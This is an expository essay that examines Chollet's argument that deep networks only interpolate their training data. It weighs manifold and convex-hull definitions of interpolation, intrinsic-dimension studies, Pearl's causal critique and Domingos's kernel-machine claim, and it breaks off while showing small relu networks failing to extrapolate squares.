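# Do Deep Networks Reason, or Only Interpolate Their Training Data?

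## The argument that deep learning is curve fitting

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of writing out their rules by hand. Most current systems that recognise images, transcribe speech, translate or hold a conversation use it. Critics have long argued that such a program is only a curve fitted to data. In their view, it handles a new input by interpolating between the examples it was trained on, which is not reasoning.

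François Chollet, who wrote the deep learning library Keras, has made the argument most fully. He published it on The Keras Blog in May 2017 in *The limitations of deep learning*, an essay adapted from his textbook. *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025), by Chollet and Watson, restates it at length in Chollet's first person.

### What a deep network is

A deep network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. For a photograph the input is the brightness of each pixel; for text it is numbers standing for words or pieces of words. In between lie the layers, each of which does a small calculation and hands the result to the next. In the simplest kind, a layer computes

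output = relu(W · input + b)

where W is a table of numbers, b is a list of numbers, and relu replaces every negative value with zero. The numbers in W and b are the weights, and they hold whatever the network has learned. The relu step looks trivial, but depth would be useless without something like it. Two layers that lack it compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is one layer of the same form, so a stack of a hundred could do no more than a single layer does.

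Training finds the weights, which start as small random values. The training program draws a batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a single number for how far the outputs miss the right answers. Then it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the case of one weight: at 0.3 the loss is 0.5, at 0.35 it is 0.6, at 0.25 it is 0.4, so the weight should come down. Trying out values like this for billions of weights would be hopeless. Gradient descent instead uses calculus to get the direction for all of them at once:

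new weights = old weights − step × gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent depends on small changes in the weights producing small, predictable changes in the loss, and the curve-fitting argument starts from that requirement.

A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. If one shuffles the labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8, even a fairly small network still lowers its training loss by memorising them, but it gets no better at labelling new digits. Practitioners therefore hold some examples out of training. They use validation data to choose settings such as the number of layers, and they keep the test data for one final measurement, because every choice based on a score leaks information about the scored examples into the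 model. Generalization means performance on data the model has never seen.

Test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples. A high score on held-out MNIST digits therefore shows how well a network classifies new digits of the same sort, but not how it would treat digits painted on a wall. Inputs from a different source, or made by a different rule, are called out-of-distribution, and most of the dispute about reasoning concerns them.

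A language model is a deep network that outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, given all the tokens so far. Predicting a whole passage at once is not feasible, because the number of possible passages is too large. *Language models and the Transformer*, in *Deep Learning with Python*, calculates that a vocabulary of 20,000 words already allows 160 quadrillion four-word sequences. So a surrounding program runs the network, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Large language models have billions of weights, mostly arranged in a design called the Transformer. *Deep Learning with Python* describes the model produced by the first stage of training as fancy autocomplete for the internet. Further training on pairs of instructions and good responses makes it usable as a chatbot.

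A chain of thought is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer and then uses as part of the input for that answer. Test-time computation is the wider category of work done on a particular problem after training. It includes generating long chains of thought, searching among candidate solutions, and further updating the model's weights on the examples that come with the problem.

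### Digits and crumpled paper

An MNIST digit is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. That allows 256^784 different images, a number 1,889 digits long. Nearly all of them look like television static. *Deep Learning with Python* points out that the few that look like handwriting are not scattered at random among the rest. A handwritten 4 that is altered slightly is still a 4. Any two digits are also connected by a series of intermediate images, each barely different from the last, that stay digit-like apart from some ambiguous shapes near the border between two classes.

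The digits form a manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions inside a space of many dimensions (here, 784). Close up, a manifold looks flat, just as a curve looks straight under a strong enough magnifying glass. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data such as images or speech lie on or near low-dimensional manifolds.

The path between two digits has to follow the manifold, because averaging a 2 and a 7 pixel by pixel usually gives two faint, overlapping numerals instead of a digit. Interpolation, in Chollet's sense, means moving along the manifold, with the network handling a new input by relating it to training examples that lie nearby on it.

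Chollet compares each layer of a deep network to one finger movement in uncrumpling a ball of paper. The ball is made of two sheets, one red and one blue, crumpled together. Each sheet represents a class of data, such as cats or dogs, and the ball represents the input data, with the two classes close together everywhere. After enough movements, the sheets lie open and apart, and red is easy to tell from blue.

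In Chollet's analogy, fingers can bend and stretch the paper but not tear it. Training puts a similar restriction on networks. Gradient descent needs a differentiable function, so Chollet argues that the whole transformation has to be smooth and continuous. This is slightly loose, since relu has a corner at zero, and a network built from it is continuous but not strictly smooth. The corner makes little difference to the argument. A bigger problem is that a continuous function can climb from 0 to 1 across an arbitrarily narrow gap, and so match a yes-or-no rule everywhere outside that gap. Continuity alone therefore rules out very little, and the argument needs further claims about what data look like and what training finds.

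### The five premises

Chollet does not number his steps, but they separate into five:

- **P1.** Natural data lie on or near manifolds of few dimensions.
- **P2.** A trained network is a smooth curve fitted to data, and it generalizes by interpolating along those manifolds.
- **P3.** It is therefore reliable only where the training data are dense.
- **P4.** Reasoning needs discrete procedures, which such curves either cannot represent or cannot learn.
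- **P5.** Larger models and more data make the sampling denser but leave the kind of generalization unchanged.

In 2017 Chollet assumed P1, writing of the manifold of the input data without arguing that there is one. The third edition asserts P1 for all natural data, giving faces, the shapes of trees, the human voice and even natural language as examples, and adds that it is accurate as far as anyone knows. Including language matters because the argument would not otherwise apply to language models. Language is also the least obvious example, because one sentence does not turn into another by imperceptible steps, at least not until a network has converted its words into vectors.

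The two versions differ most in their wording of P2. The essay describes a network as a chain of continuous transformations from one data manifold to another, and doesn't mention interpolation. By 2025 Chollet had added a mechanism. A network with enough weights could fit anything, including noise, and if training runs long enough it will memorize its data. But gradient descent fits the curve gradually, and at some point during training the curve roughly follows the surface on which the data lie. A network stopped at that point can make sense of new inputs that fall between the ones it was trained on. On this account, the ability to generalize comes more from the structure of the data than from any property of the network.

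He extends the idea to language models by comparing a Transformer to a database whose entries lie on a continuous surface, so that a user can retrieve points between the entries as well as the entries themselves. The entries include facts and what he calls vector programs, such as one that rewrites a text in the style of Shakespeare. In his account, a model asked to explain list sorting in the style of a pirate retrieves knowledge about sorting and a style program, then applies the program to that knowledge.

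This extension makes P2 harder to test. Interpolation between digits has a fairly definite meaning, but almost any success could be described after the fact as interpolation between stored programs, in a space nobody can inspect directly. Chollet does predict that a language model will fail on a problem with no direct equivalent in its training data. But people often decide whether a problem had such an equivalent only after they have seen the model's answer.

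P3 has hardly changed. Both versions require a dense sampling of the input space, and the later one adds that density matters most near the boundary between classes. Both use the example of a moon landing, where a network learning launch settings from trials would need thousands or even millions of launches, whereas engineers with a physical theory need one or a few. *Deep Learning with Python* adds a smaller example, in which a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mistakes a sofa with a leopard-print cover for a leopard.

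From P3, Chollet draws a distinction between two kinds of generalization. Local generalization is handling inputs close to past data, including variations that the developers anticipated and included in the training set, such as changes in camera angle or lighting. Extreme generalization is adapting to radically new situations with little or no new data, which he says humans do through abstraction and reasoning. The third edition adds an intermediate level, broad generalization, for systems that can handle unforeseen situations within one domain, such as a household robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

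P4 takes the argument from "unreliable far from the data" to "not reasoning", and it contains two claims. The first, which Chollet makes in both versions, is that most programs cannot be computed by any network of practical size. The second is that even where such a network exists, training may not find it, because the transformation is too complicated or because suitable data do not exist. Someone could refute the first claim by constructing the weights by hand, but could refute the second only by training a network that learns the procedure.

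His examples mostly concern learning. A Transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of written sums becomes very accurate but not perfect. He says this is because it guesses by interpolating between sums it has seen and never encodes the rule for carrying. He says large language models without a calculator are about 70% accurate on addition, but he doesn't name the models or give the length of the numbers. In his sorting example, a network trained at great expense on lists of five numbers must be completely retrained for lists of ten, while a few lines of ordinary code can sort lists of any length.

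Chollet also concedes in the third edition that discrete programs could be embedded in continuous manifolds, which is in tension with the claim about representation. A polynomial with enough coefficients can similarly pass through any finite set of points, but it may be wrong at the next one. After this concession, P4 is mainly a doubt that gradient descent will find the general rule when a patchwork fits the training examples equally well.

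P5 responds to someone who accepts P3 but might reply that more data is the cure. Chollet himself tells readers that nothing improves a deep learning model as much as more or better training data, but he denies that this changes what sort of thing the model does. In 2017 he wrote on the Keras Blog that more layers and more data could "only superficially palliate" the problems. In 2025 he reported no progress on them, even though models had grown by four or five orders of magnitude. He also says that more than 25,000 people work full time on training data for language models, reviewing failures and supplying better answers, which in his terms patches one spot on the surface after another.

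The problem with P5 is that training data dense enough to cover everything people ordinarily ask would make a network look to them just as if it had changed in kind. They could tell the difference only by testing it on inputs outside the region the data covers.

### What Chollet kept and what he changed

Eight years later, the closing chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* keeps much of the essay's text and repeats its account of layers and paper balls almost word for word. In 2017 Chollet listed programming, along with the scientific method and long-term planning, among the things deep learning could not do with any amount of data. He imagined millions of product descriptions paired with the source code that engineers had written for them, and argued that no network trained on these pairs could turn a new description into a working codebase. Language models now write software, and the third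 edition does not repeat the prediction. It bases its case on unfamiliar puzzles, on answers that change when someone rewords the question, and on arithmetic.

The book also narrows the essay's argument from deep learning models in general to those that work "on their own" with weights that stay fixed after training. It makes an exception for systems that search or keep learning while they work on a problem. Chollet says that one of these, OpenAI's o3, showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to deal with novelty.

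The exception is wider than it may look. During a chain of thought, the model applies the same fixed curve repeatedly, with its weights unchanged, to a text that grows by one token each time. But choosing a token is a discrete step, so a loop that feeds each choice back in is no longer a single smooth map from question to answer. Chollet concedes a version of this point for an older design, the recurrent network, which he describes as geometric transformations inside a loop and therefore slightly less limited than a plain stack of layers. P4 could therefore hold for one pass through a network but not for a system that makes ten thousand passes and writes down its intermediate results.

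### The same phrase from Pearl, a related one from Darwiche

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities, did much to popularize the description of deep learning as "curve fitting". Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes him as saying that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". His complaint is that associations cannot answer causal questions. His examples are what would happen if a government banned cigarettes, and what would have happened to a person if they had finished high school. A falling barometer and an approaching storm also go together in the data, but the pattern does not reveal which causes the other. P(X, Y) equals both P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y), so a learner may factor the same observations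 in either direction. The two causal readings differ only in what they predict about interventions, such as pushing the needle down by hand, which does not bring rain.

Chollet's P3 allows that a network becomes reliable wherever the sampling is dense enough, but denser data would not satisfy Pearl, because he is asking for a different kind of knowledge. A network might extrapolate perfectly and still fail his test. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) write that no volume of data lets a learning program grasp whether a rooster's crowing makes the sun rise or the other way round. Pearl's mathematical point holds only if the learner just watches. A program that carries out experiments, or that trains on written reports of them, has more than association to work with, though how much more is a separate matter. Still, when asked whether machine learning failed to impress him, Pearl answered that he was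 very impressed, since nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems.

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, distinguished functions from models. Suppose a lever rests on top of a balloon. One can record how much air is blown in and where the lever ends up, then fit a function that predicts the lever's position. That function cannot predict what happens when somebody pinches the balloon, which requires a model of the mechanism. Pearl's argument is similar, but Darwiche was mainly interested in what the success of neural networks had revealed about the tasks. Recognising objects or speech turned out to need only functions compact enough to store and to estimate from examples. People had also lowered their standards, for instance by accepting a rough translation of a web page where earlier researchers had wanted a program that understood the text.

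He was more cautious than Chollet about whether functions could also approximate higher cognitive tasks. He treated it as an open question about how large the functions would have to be and how many errors users would tolerate. His version has no equivalent of P4's "cannot", and a larger network that did the job well enough would extend the range of tasks that functions can approximate.

### Two questions inside the word "reasoning"

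When people ask whether a network reasons, they may be asking whether its answers stay right on unfamiliar inputs or what process produces them. These questions can have different answers. A table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 contains no errors, but looking up an entry is not adding. A child who carries correctly but occasionally miscopies a digit is adding, even though some of the sums are wrong.

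Behaviour is still the usual evidence about process. Chollet would set a brand-new problem to distinguish a student who has memorised three years of exam papers from one who understands the subject, and the table of sums fails the same kind of test at the first five-digit number. A workable definition that covers both process and behaviour is that reasoning means reaching an answer by a procedure that stays correct on inputs unlike those used in training. This definition leaves aside whether the system understands anything in the way a person does. Chollet denies that too, but for a separate reason, which is that human understanding grows out of having a body and senses.

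P2 describes a process, and P3 is a prediction about behaviour derived from it. If a network keeps giving right answers far from its training data, at least one of these premises is wrong. Failure far from the data is weaker evidence for them, because it is consistent with P3 but could also have a more mundane cause, such as how a language model's tokenizer splits long numbers.

The argument then depends on how we measure distance from the training data. A photograph of a chair turned on its side differs from the upright photograph in almost every pixel, though it shows the same chair. A sum of two forty-digit numbers differs from a sum of two four-digit numbers only in length. These inputs are close to familiar ones by one measure and well outside the training data by another.

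## What "manifold" and "interpolation" mean

Chollet measures distance from the training data along the data manifold, so his argument depends on such a manifold existing and having few dimensions (P1). Researchers can roughly check this by estimating the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the examples vary. Photographs of a one-handed clock may have thousands of pixels each, but if only the hand moves, their intrinsic dimension is one.

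### Estimating dimension from distances

The usual method looks at how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. If points lie evenly along a line, a search that reaches twice as far finds twice as many of them. On a flat sheet it finds four times as many, and in a solid block eight times. In general, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^d, where d is the dimension. A formula that Levina and Bickel derived in 2004 turns this into an estimate for an example x and its k nearest neighbours:

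d̂(x) = [ 1/(k−1) · Σ log( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]⁻¹, summing over j = 1, …, k−1

T_j(x) is the straight-line distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and log is the natural logarithm. With k = 2, the sum has one term. If the second neighbour is twice as far away as the first, the estimate is 1/log 2, or about 1.4. If it is only 10% farther away, the estimate is 1/log 1.1, or about 10.5. Nearly equal distances therefore indicate many dimensions. To get one figure for a whole dataset, researchers average the quantity in the square brackets over all examples and then invert the average. The formula assumes that the data are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood.

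Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied it to seven image collections. Their estimates for four of them were:

| Collection | Numbers per image | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
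| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope and colleagues also tested the formula on artificial images. They generated pictures of basenji dogs with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and set all but ten of the numbers to zero. The set of pictures could therefore have at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled near ten.

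This check covers a low dimension, where such formulas work best. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, compared eight methods on surfaces of known dimension. Most of them, including this one, underestimated high dimensions, and adding random noise to the data raised every method's estimates. Photographs contain noise, so the two errors may partly cancel, by an unknown amount. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, estimated a dimension of 22 for pictures of golden retrievers that BigGAN generated by varying 120 numbers. When they varied only one number, the estimate was 3, which is too high.

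Errors of this size barely affect P1. Even at ten times the highest estimate, ImageNet's dimension would be 430, far below the 150,528 numbers in each image. The errors matter more for P3, which ties reliability to dense sampling, because the number of images needed to cover a space evenly grows exponentially with its dimension. A million images spread evenly over 43 dimensions would provide fewer than two positions in each direction, since 1.38^43 is about a million. Halving the gaps everywhere would take 2^43, or nearly nine trillion, times as many images. Real photographs are not spread evenly, and a classifier can ignore directions such as lighting that do not affect the label, but a million images are still far from a dense sample. Networks trained on ImageNet nevertheless label most new photographs from the same source correctly. Low intrinsic dimension helps, since Pope and colleagues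 found that networks needed fewer examples to learn from data with fewer dimensions, but it cannot fully explain this accuracy.

### Several surfaces instead of one

In the usual definition, a manifold has the same dimension everywhere. That seems wrong even for handwritten digits, because an 8 takes more to describe than a 1. Brown and colleagues proposed that images lie on a union of manifolds, several separate surfaces that can have different dimensions.

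To test whether the surfaces are separate, Brown and colleagues used a limitation of a common type of image generator, which passes random numbers from one connected region through a continuous function. Such a function cannot split the region, so if the real images lie on separate surfaces, the generator will also produce images from the gaps between them. The researchers therefore trained a separate generator on each class of images and compared the results with those of a single generator with the same computing budget. They scored the images with FID, a standard measure of quality on which lower is better. Separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the images into random groups made both scores worse, so the improvement did not come simply from having more networks.

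The evidence is indirect, since a generator might also do better on one class because that class is less varied. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training pictures per class, the separate generators did much worse than the single one, and Brown and colleagues suspected a shortage of data. They also estimated the dimension of each class and found that the estimates varied widely within every collection except SVHN.

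If they are right, Chollet's description of MNIST needs to change. He says that a series of digit-like images connects any two digits, but the path from a 2 to an 8 may have to pass through images that don't look like digits. His analogy of a crumpled paper ball fits the evidence better, since it has a separate sheet for each class. Interpolation could then work within a class but not between classes.

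*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that the true dimension of the data cannot rise from one layer to the next. Nearly all layers have a limit on how much they can stretch the distance between two points, and a function with such a limit can flatten a sheet into a line but cannot turn a line into a sheet. Yet researchers who tried to follow the uncrumpling by estimating the dimension after each layer found that the estimates rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones. They often took this pattern as a sign that the network was forming abstractions. The rise must reflect something other than the true dimension. In the language models that Schulte and Rügamer examined, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers, which moved the ratios in the formula towards one and raised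 the estimate. Estimates for raw images do not run into this contradiction, though they come from the same formula.

### Does language lie on a manifold?

P1 has weaker support for language. A language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the embeddings of GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B, four older models with public weights. For each token, they counted how many others lay within a given distance. If the embeddings lie on a manifold, a plot of the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of the distance is close to a straight line, and its slope is the manifold's dimension. A statistically significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold around that token.

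Robinson and colleagues found such changes at 68 of GPT2's 50,257 tokens and at between 33 and 54 tokens in each of the other models. Many of these tokens were fragments of words or could appear only at the start of a word. One such point is enough to stop a surface from being a manifold. Over 99.8% of the tokens in every model passed the test, but passing does not confirm that the surface is a manifold. The test also assumes that the surface does not bend too sharply. The researchers set this limit by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and a manifold that curved more tightly could produce the same changes of slope. They predicted that prompts containing the irregular tokens would get less stable answers, but did not measure this.

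The slopes are a bigger problem for P1. Over short distances, the median dimension was 48 in Mistral7B, 389 in GPT2 and 4,096 in Llemma7B. Each Llemma7B embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers, so by this measure its tokens do not lie on a low-dimensional surface. Over longer distances, the medians fell to between 5 and 14. The dimension of the embeddings therefore depends heavily on the model and on the distance over which it is measured.

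Schulte and Rügamer raise a simpler objection. A model's vocabulary is finite, and any finite set of points has dimension zero. The set of values a continuous network computes from token sequences of limited length also has dimension zero. Digital photographs are finite in number too, but they are rounded measurements of light that varies continuously, so it is reasonable to imagine a smooth surface behind them. The word "monitor" is not a rounded measurement of any continuous quantity. A manifold of language can still be a useful analogy for how a model arranges meanings, but Chollet's case against language models relies on that analogy more heavily than his case about photographs does.

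### Interpolation as exact fit

"Interpolation" has caused more confusion than "manifold" because people in this dispute use it to mean different things. Statisticians often say that a model interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly. This sense concerns only the examples the model was trained on.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran a harder version of the shuffled-label experiment. They gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures a random label, and standard image networks still reached zero training error with unchanged training settings. The networks also fitted random labels when the pictures were random noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can match any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is 103,072 weights,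 far fewer than ordinary image networks have.

When trained with the correct labels, the same networks also fitted the training pictures exactly, yet they classified new pictures well. So a network that can memorise its training data can still generalise.

Statistics textbooks used to warn against fitting the training data exactly, because they expected the error on new data to fall as a model gets larger and then rise once the model has enough freedom to fit the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) found that the error peaks at about the size where the model can just manage an exact fit, then falls again as the model grows further. They called this double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern image networks and Transformers, most clearly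 when some of the training labels were wrong.

Fitting a polynomial shows why there is a peak. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through ten given points, and if the points are noisy, it may have to swing wildly between them. With a thousand coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through the same points, and some of them swing much less. A fitting method that tends to find small coefficients can find one of these. Something similar seems to happen in large networks, although researchers only partly understand why gradient descent finds such solutions.

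This complicates Chollet's account of P2, in which a network generalizes because training stops while the curve still roughly follows the data. Large networks can often train well past the point of exact fit and still generalize. Chollet could reply that their final curve is also smooth and follows the manifold, but then stopping early would not explain why they generalize.

### Interpolation as the convex hull

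A second definition is geometric. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For nails in a board, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, say that a model interpolates when a new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs and extrapolates when it does not. They warn readers not to confuse this with exact fit. People often shorten the paper's thesis to "everything is extrapolation".

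Their theoretical argument is a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, as d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. The threshold is about 51 points for d = 20 and about 10^13 for d = 100.

That statement is not quite right, and correcting it strengthens their argument. Bárány and Füredi's threshold concerns the chance that all N points are corners of the hull, with none of them inside it. Getting one new point inside takes far more than 51 points in 20 dimensions, as a short argument shows. Suppose that z lies in the hull of points x₁, …, x_N, all taken from a ball of radius 1 centred at the origin. Since z is a weighted average of the xᵢ, the product z·z is the same weighted average of the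 products z·xᵢ. At least one xᵢ must therefore satisfy z·xᵢ ≥ z·z. This inequality holds exactly when z lies inside the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to xᵢ. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2, and so at most 1/2^d of the volume of the large one. Together the N smaller balls cover the hull, which means that

probability that a new point falls inside the hull ≤ N / 2^d

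In 20 dimensions, the chance is at most 0.005% with 51 points, and more than half a million points are needed for an even chance. In 100 dimensions, the chance is less than one in 10^17 even with 10^13 points.

Balestriero and colleagues also measured real photographs, which are not drawn uniformly from a ball. They passed ImageNet pictures through ResNet18, an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet, which converts each picture into 512 numbers called features. They picked some of the features at random and checked how many of 100,000 test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Adding features can move a picture out of the hull but never into it, so with all 512, practically every test picture lies outside.

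They ran the same test on an untrained ResNet18 with random weights, and the shares were almost the same at 91%, 30% and 3%. Whether a picture falls inside the hull therefore depends mostly on how many coordinates one counts, and hardly at all on what the network has learned. This fits Balestriero and colleagues' argument that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model will do on new data.

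They anticipated the reply that images lie on a low-dimensional manifold. In one experiment, they drew points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through a high-dimensional space. The number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially. This growth depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve, not on the dimension of the curve itself.

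### Interpolation along the surface

A circle shows why that experiment does not settle the matter. Four training points at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle of radius 1 have coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their convex hull is a tilted square, the set of points where |x| + |y| ≤ 1. A new point at 45 degrees on the same circle is roughly (0.707, 0.707). Its coordinates add up to about 1.41, so it lies outside the hull and counts as extrapolation by Balestriero and colleagues' definition.

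Averaging the coordinates of the new point's two neighbours gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle. Averaging their angles instead gives (0 + 90)/2 = 45 degrees, which is correct and puts the new point halfway between its neighbours along the circle. Chollet uses "interpolation" in this second sense.

Adding more training points does not make the two definitions equivalent. With a million evenly spaced points, every other point on the circle is still outside the hull, because the hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. Yet no new point is more than 0.00018 degrees from a training point. The hull definition also fails in the opposite direction, by counting points far from any data as interpolation. The centre of the circle is inside the hull of the four original points because it is their average, but no data are near it. The pixel-by-pixel blend of a 2 and a 7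 is another such point.

LeCun and his co-authors show that new inputs almost never lie in the convex hull of the training data. This doesn't refute Chollet, who never claimed that they did. It does refute a looser argument often made alongside his, that networks succeed inside the region the data enclose and fail outside it. If that region is the convex hull, networks routinely succeed outside it.

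Chollet's definition survives, but it is less precise than the one based on hulls. Anyone with the data and enough computing time can check whether a point is in a hull. To measure distance along a manifold, one has to know the manifold, and the circle example was easy only because the angle was given in advance. Even with the angle given, the average of two neighbours can be wrong. The neighbours of a point at 315 degrees are at 270 and 0, and their average is 135, on the opposite side of the circle, unless 0 is counted as 360. A network has to learn suitable coordinates for each patch of the manifold. If researchers then define the manifold by whatever coordinates make the network succeed, P2 again becomes impossible to test.

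Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to avoid this by finding the coordinates before testing them. The experiments used small networks, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that describe each image with 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. Bonnasse-Gahot trained autoencoders on these descriptions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, here of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. If the original network classified images just as well from the reproductions, the narrow layer must have kept all the information needed for classification.

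The classifier needed only four to eight coordinates. In those coordinates, nearly all the test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images, so even by LeCun's definition the networks were interpolating. With 16 coordinates, about half of the test images fell inside. These figures are broadly consistent with those of Balestriero and colleagues, who also found most test images inside the hull when they counted only ten features. The disagreement is over which coordinates to count, and Bonnasse-Gahot counts few because the classifier works just as well without the rest.

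Bonnasse-Gahot then found that, in the 16-coordinate case, distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly much better than hull membership did. The network usually labeled images correctly when they were outside the hull but close to a training image, and was more likely to mislabel images inside the hull but far from any training image. Some measures of distance did not show this pattern for the simplest networks on CIFAR-10, which were poor classifiers anyway.

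This is what P3 predicts, and it is better evidence for Chollet's view than anything about hulls. But it covers only small image classifiers and test images from the same source as the training images. Another possible explanation is that the images far from all the others are badly written digits or confusing photographs, which would be hard to label by any method. People also misread sloppy handwriting, so such errors alone don't show that a network is interpolating.

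### Are trained networks kernel machines?

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made a more general claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine is an older kind of learning program that keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them. Its output is

f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training examples, K is a measure of similarity called the kernel, the aᵢ set how much each example counts, and b is a constant. If every deep network has this form, then its answers are weighted sums of comparisons with its training data, which sounds very much like P2.

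The derivation takes only a few steps. Let f(x) be a network's output and ∇f(x) the list of its slopes with respect to the weights. Let L′ᵢ be the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the output. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the weights change at the rate −Σ L′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). The output for any input x then changes at the rate

−Σ L′ᵢ · [∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)]

The final output is the starting output plus the sum of these changes over training, which splits into one contribution from each training example. Domingos's kernel is the quantity in square brackets, added up over training. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if small changes to the weights tend to move the network's outputs for both in the same direction.

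The result holds exactly only when the steps are infinitely small and training follows the gradient of the loss over all the examples. Real training takes larger steps on random batches and often modifies the gradients, which is one reason for "approximately" in the title. Domingos's formula also differs from an ordinary kernel machine, where aᵢ and b are fixed once training ends. In his formula, b is the untrained network's output for x, and each aᵢ is an average whose weighting depends on x, so both can change from one input to the next.

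Domingos concluded that deep networks largely memorise their data and use it directly to make predictions, without discovering new representations of it. The mathematics doesn't establish that much, because inputs can be similar in his sense without being close together. Suppose a model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, is trained on two examples, 1 with the answer 3 and 2 with the answer 6. Gradient descent brings w to 3, and the model then correctly answers 3,000 for an input of 1,000. Domingos's formula describes this model too. The slope of the output with respect to w is x, so the quantity in square brackets is x·xᵢ. This is 2,000 for the input 1,000 and the training example 2, but only 4 for 2 compared with itself, so by this measure 2 is more similar to 1,000 than to itself.

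The same derivation applies to a network that has learned to carry digits correctly and to one that has stored a table of sums, as long as gradient descent trained both. It supports the part of P2 that describes training as fitting a function to examples. But P3 follows only if similarity also fades with distance from the training data, which the derivation does not imply.

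## Simple functions beyond the training range

P3 is easiest to test on functions of a single number, because different measures of distance from the data then agree. If the training inputs run from 0 to 2, an input of 4 is outside their convex hull and far from the nearest example, so predicting its output is extrapolation in the everyday sense of going beyond the range of the data.

### Squares made of straight pieces

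Two relu units are enough for a network that squares a few numbers correctly:

f(x) = relu(x) + 2 relu(x − 1)

For an input of 0, both terms are 0. For 1, the first term is 1 and the second is still 0. For 2, the sum is 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The network therefore fits these three examples of x² exactly. Between them it is slightly off, giving 2.5 instead of 2.25 at 1.5. For all x above 1, both units are active and the formula reduces to the straight line 3x − 2, so at 4 the network gives 10 instead of 16.

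More examples from the same range barely help. Suppose the network has 200 units that switch on at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.99, and its weights make it exact at all 201 points spaced 0.01 apart from 0 to 2.

| Input | True square | 2 units | 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 11.98 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 | 35.92 |

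Inside the training range, the larger network's error is at most 0.000025. Outside it, the network's output follows a line with a slope of 3.99. Even with infinitely many units, that line would only become the tangent to the curve at x = 2, which passes through 12 at x = 4.

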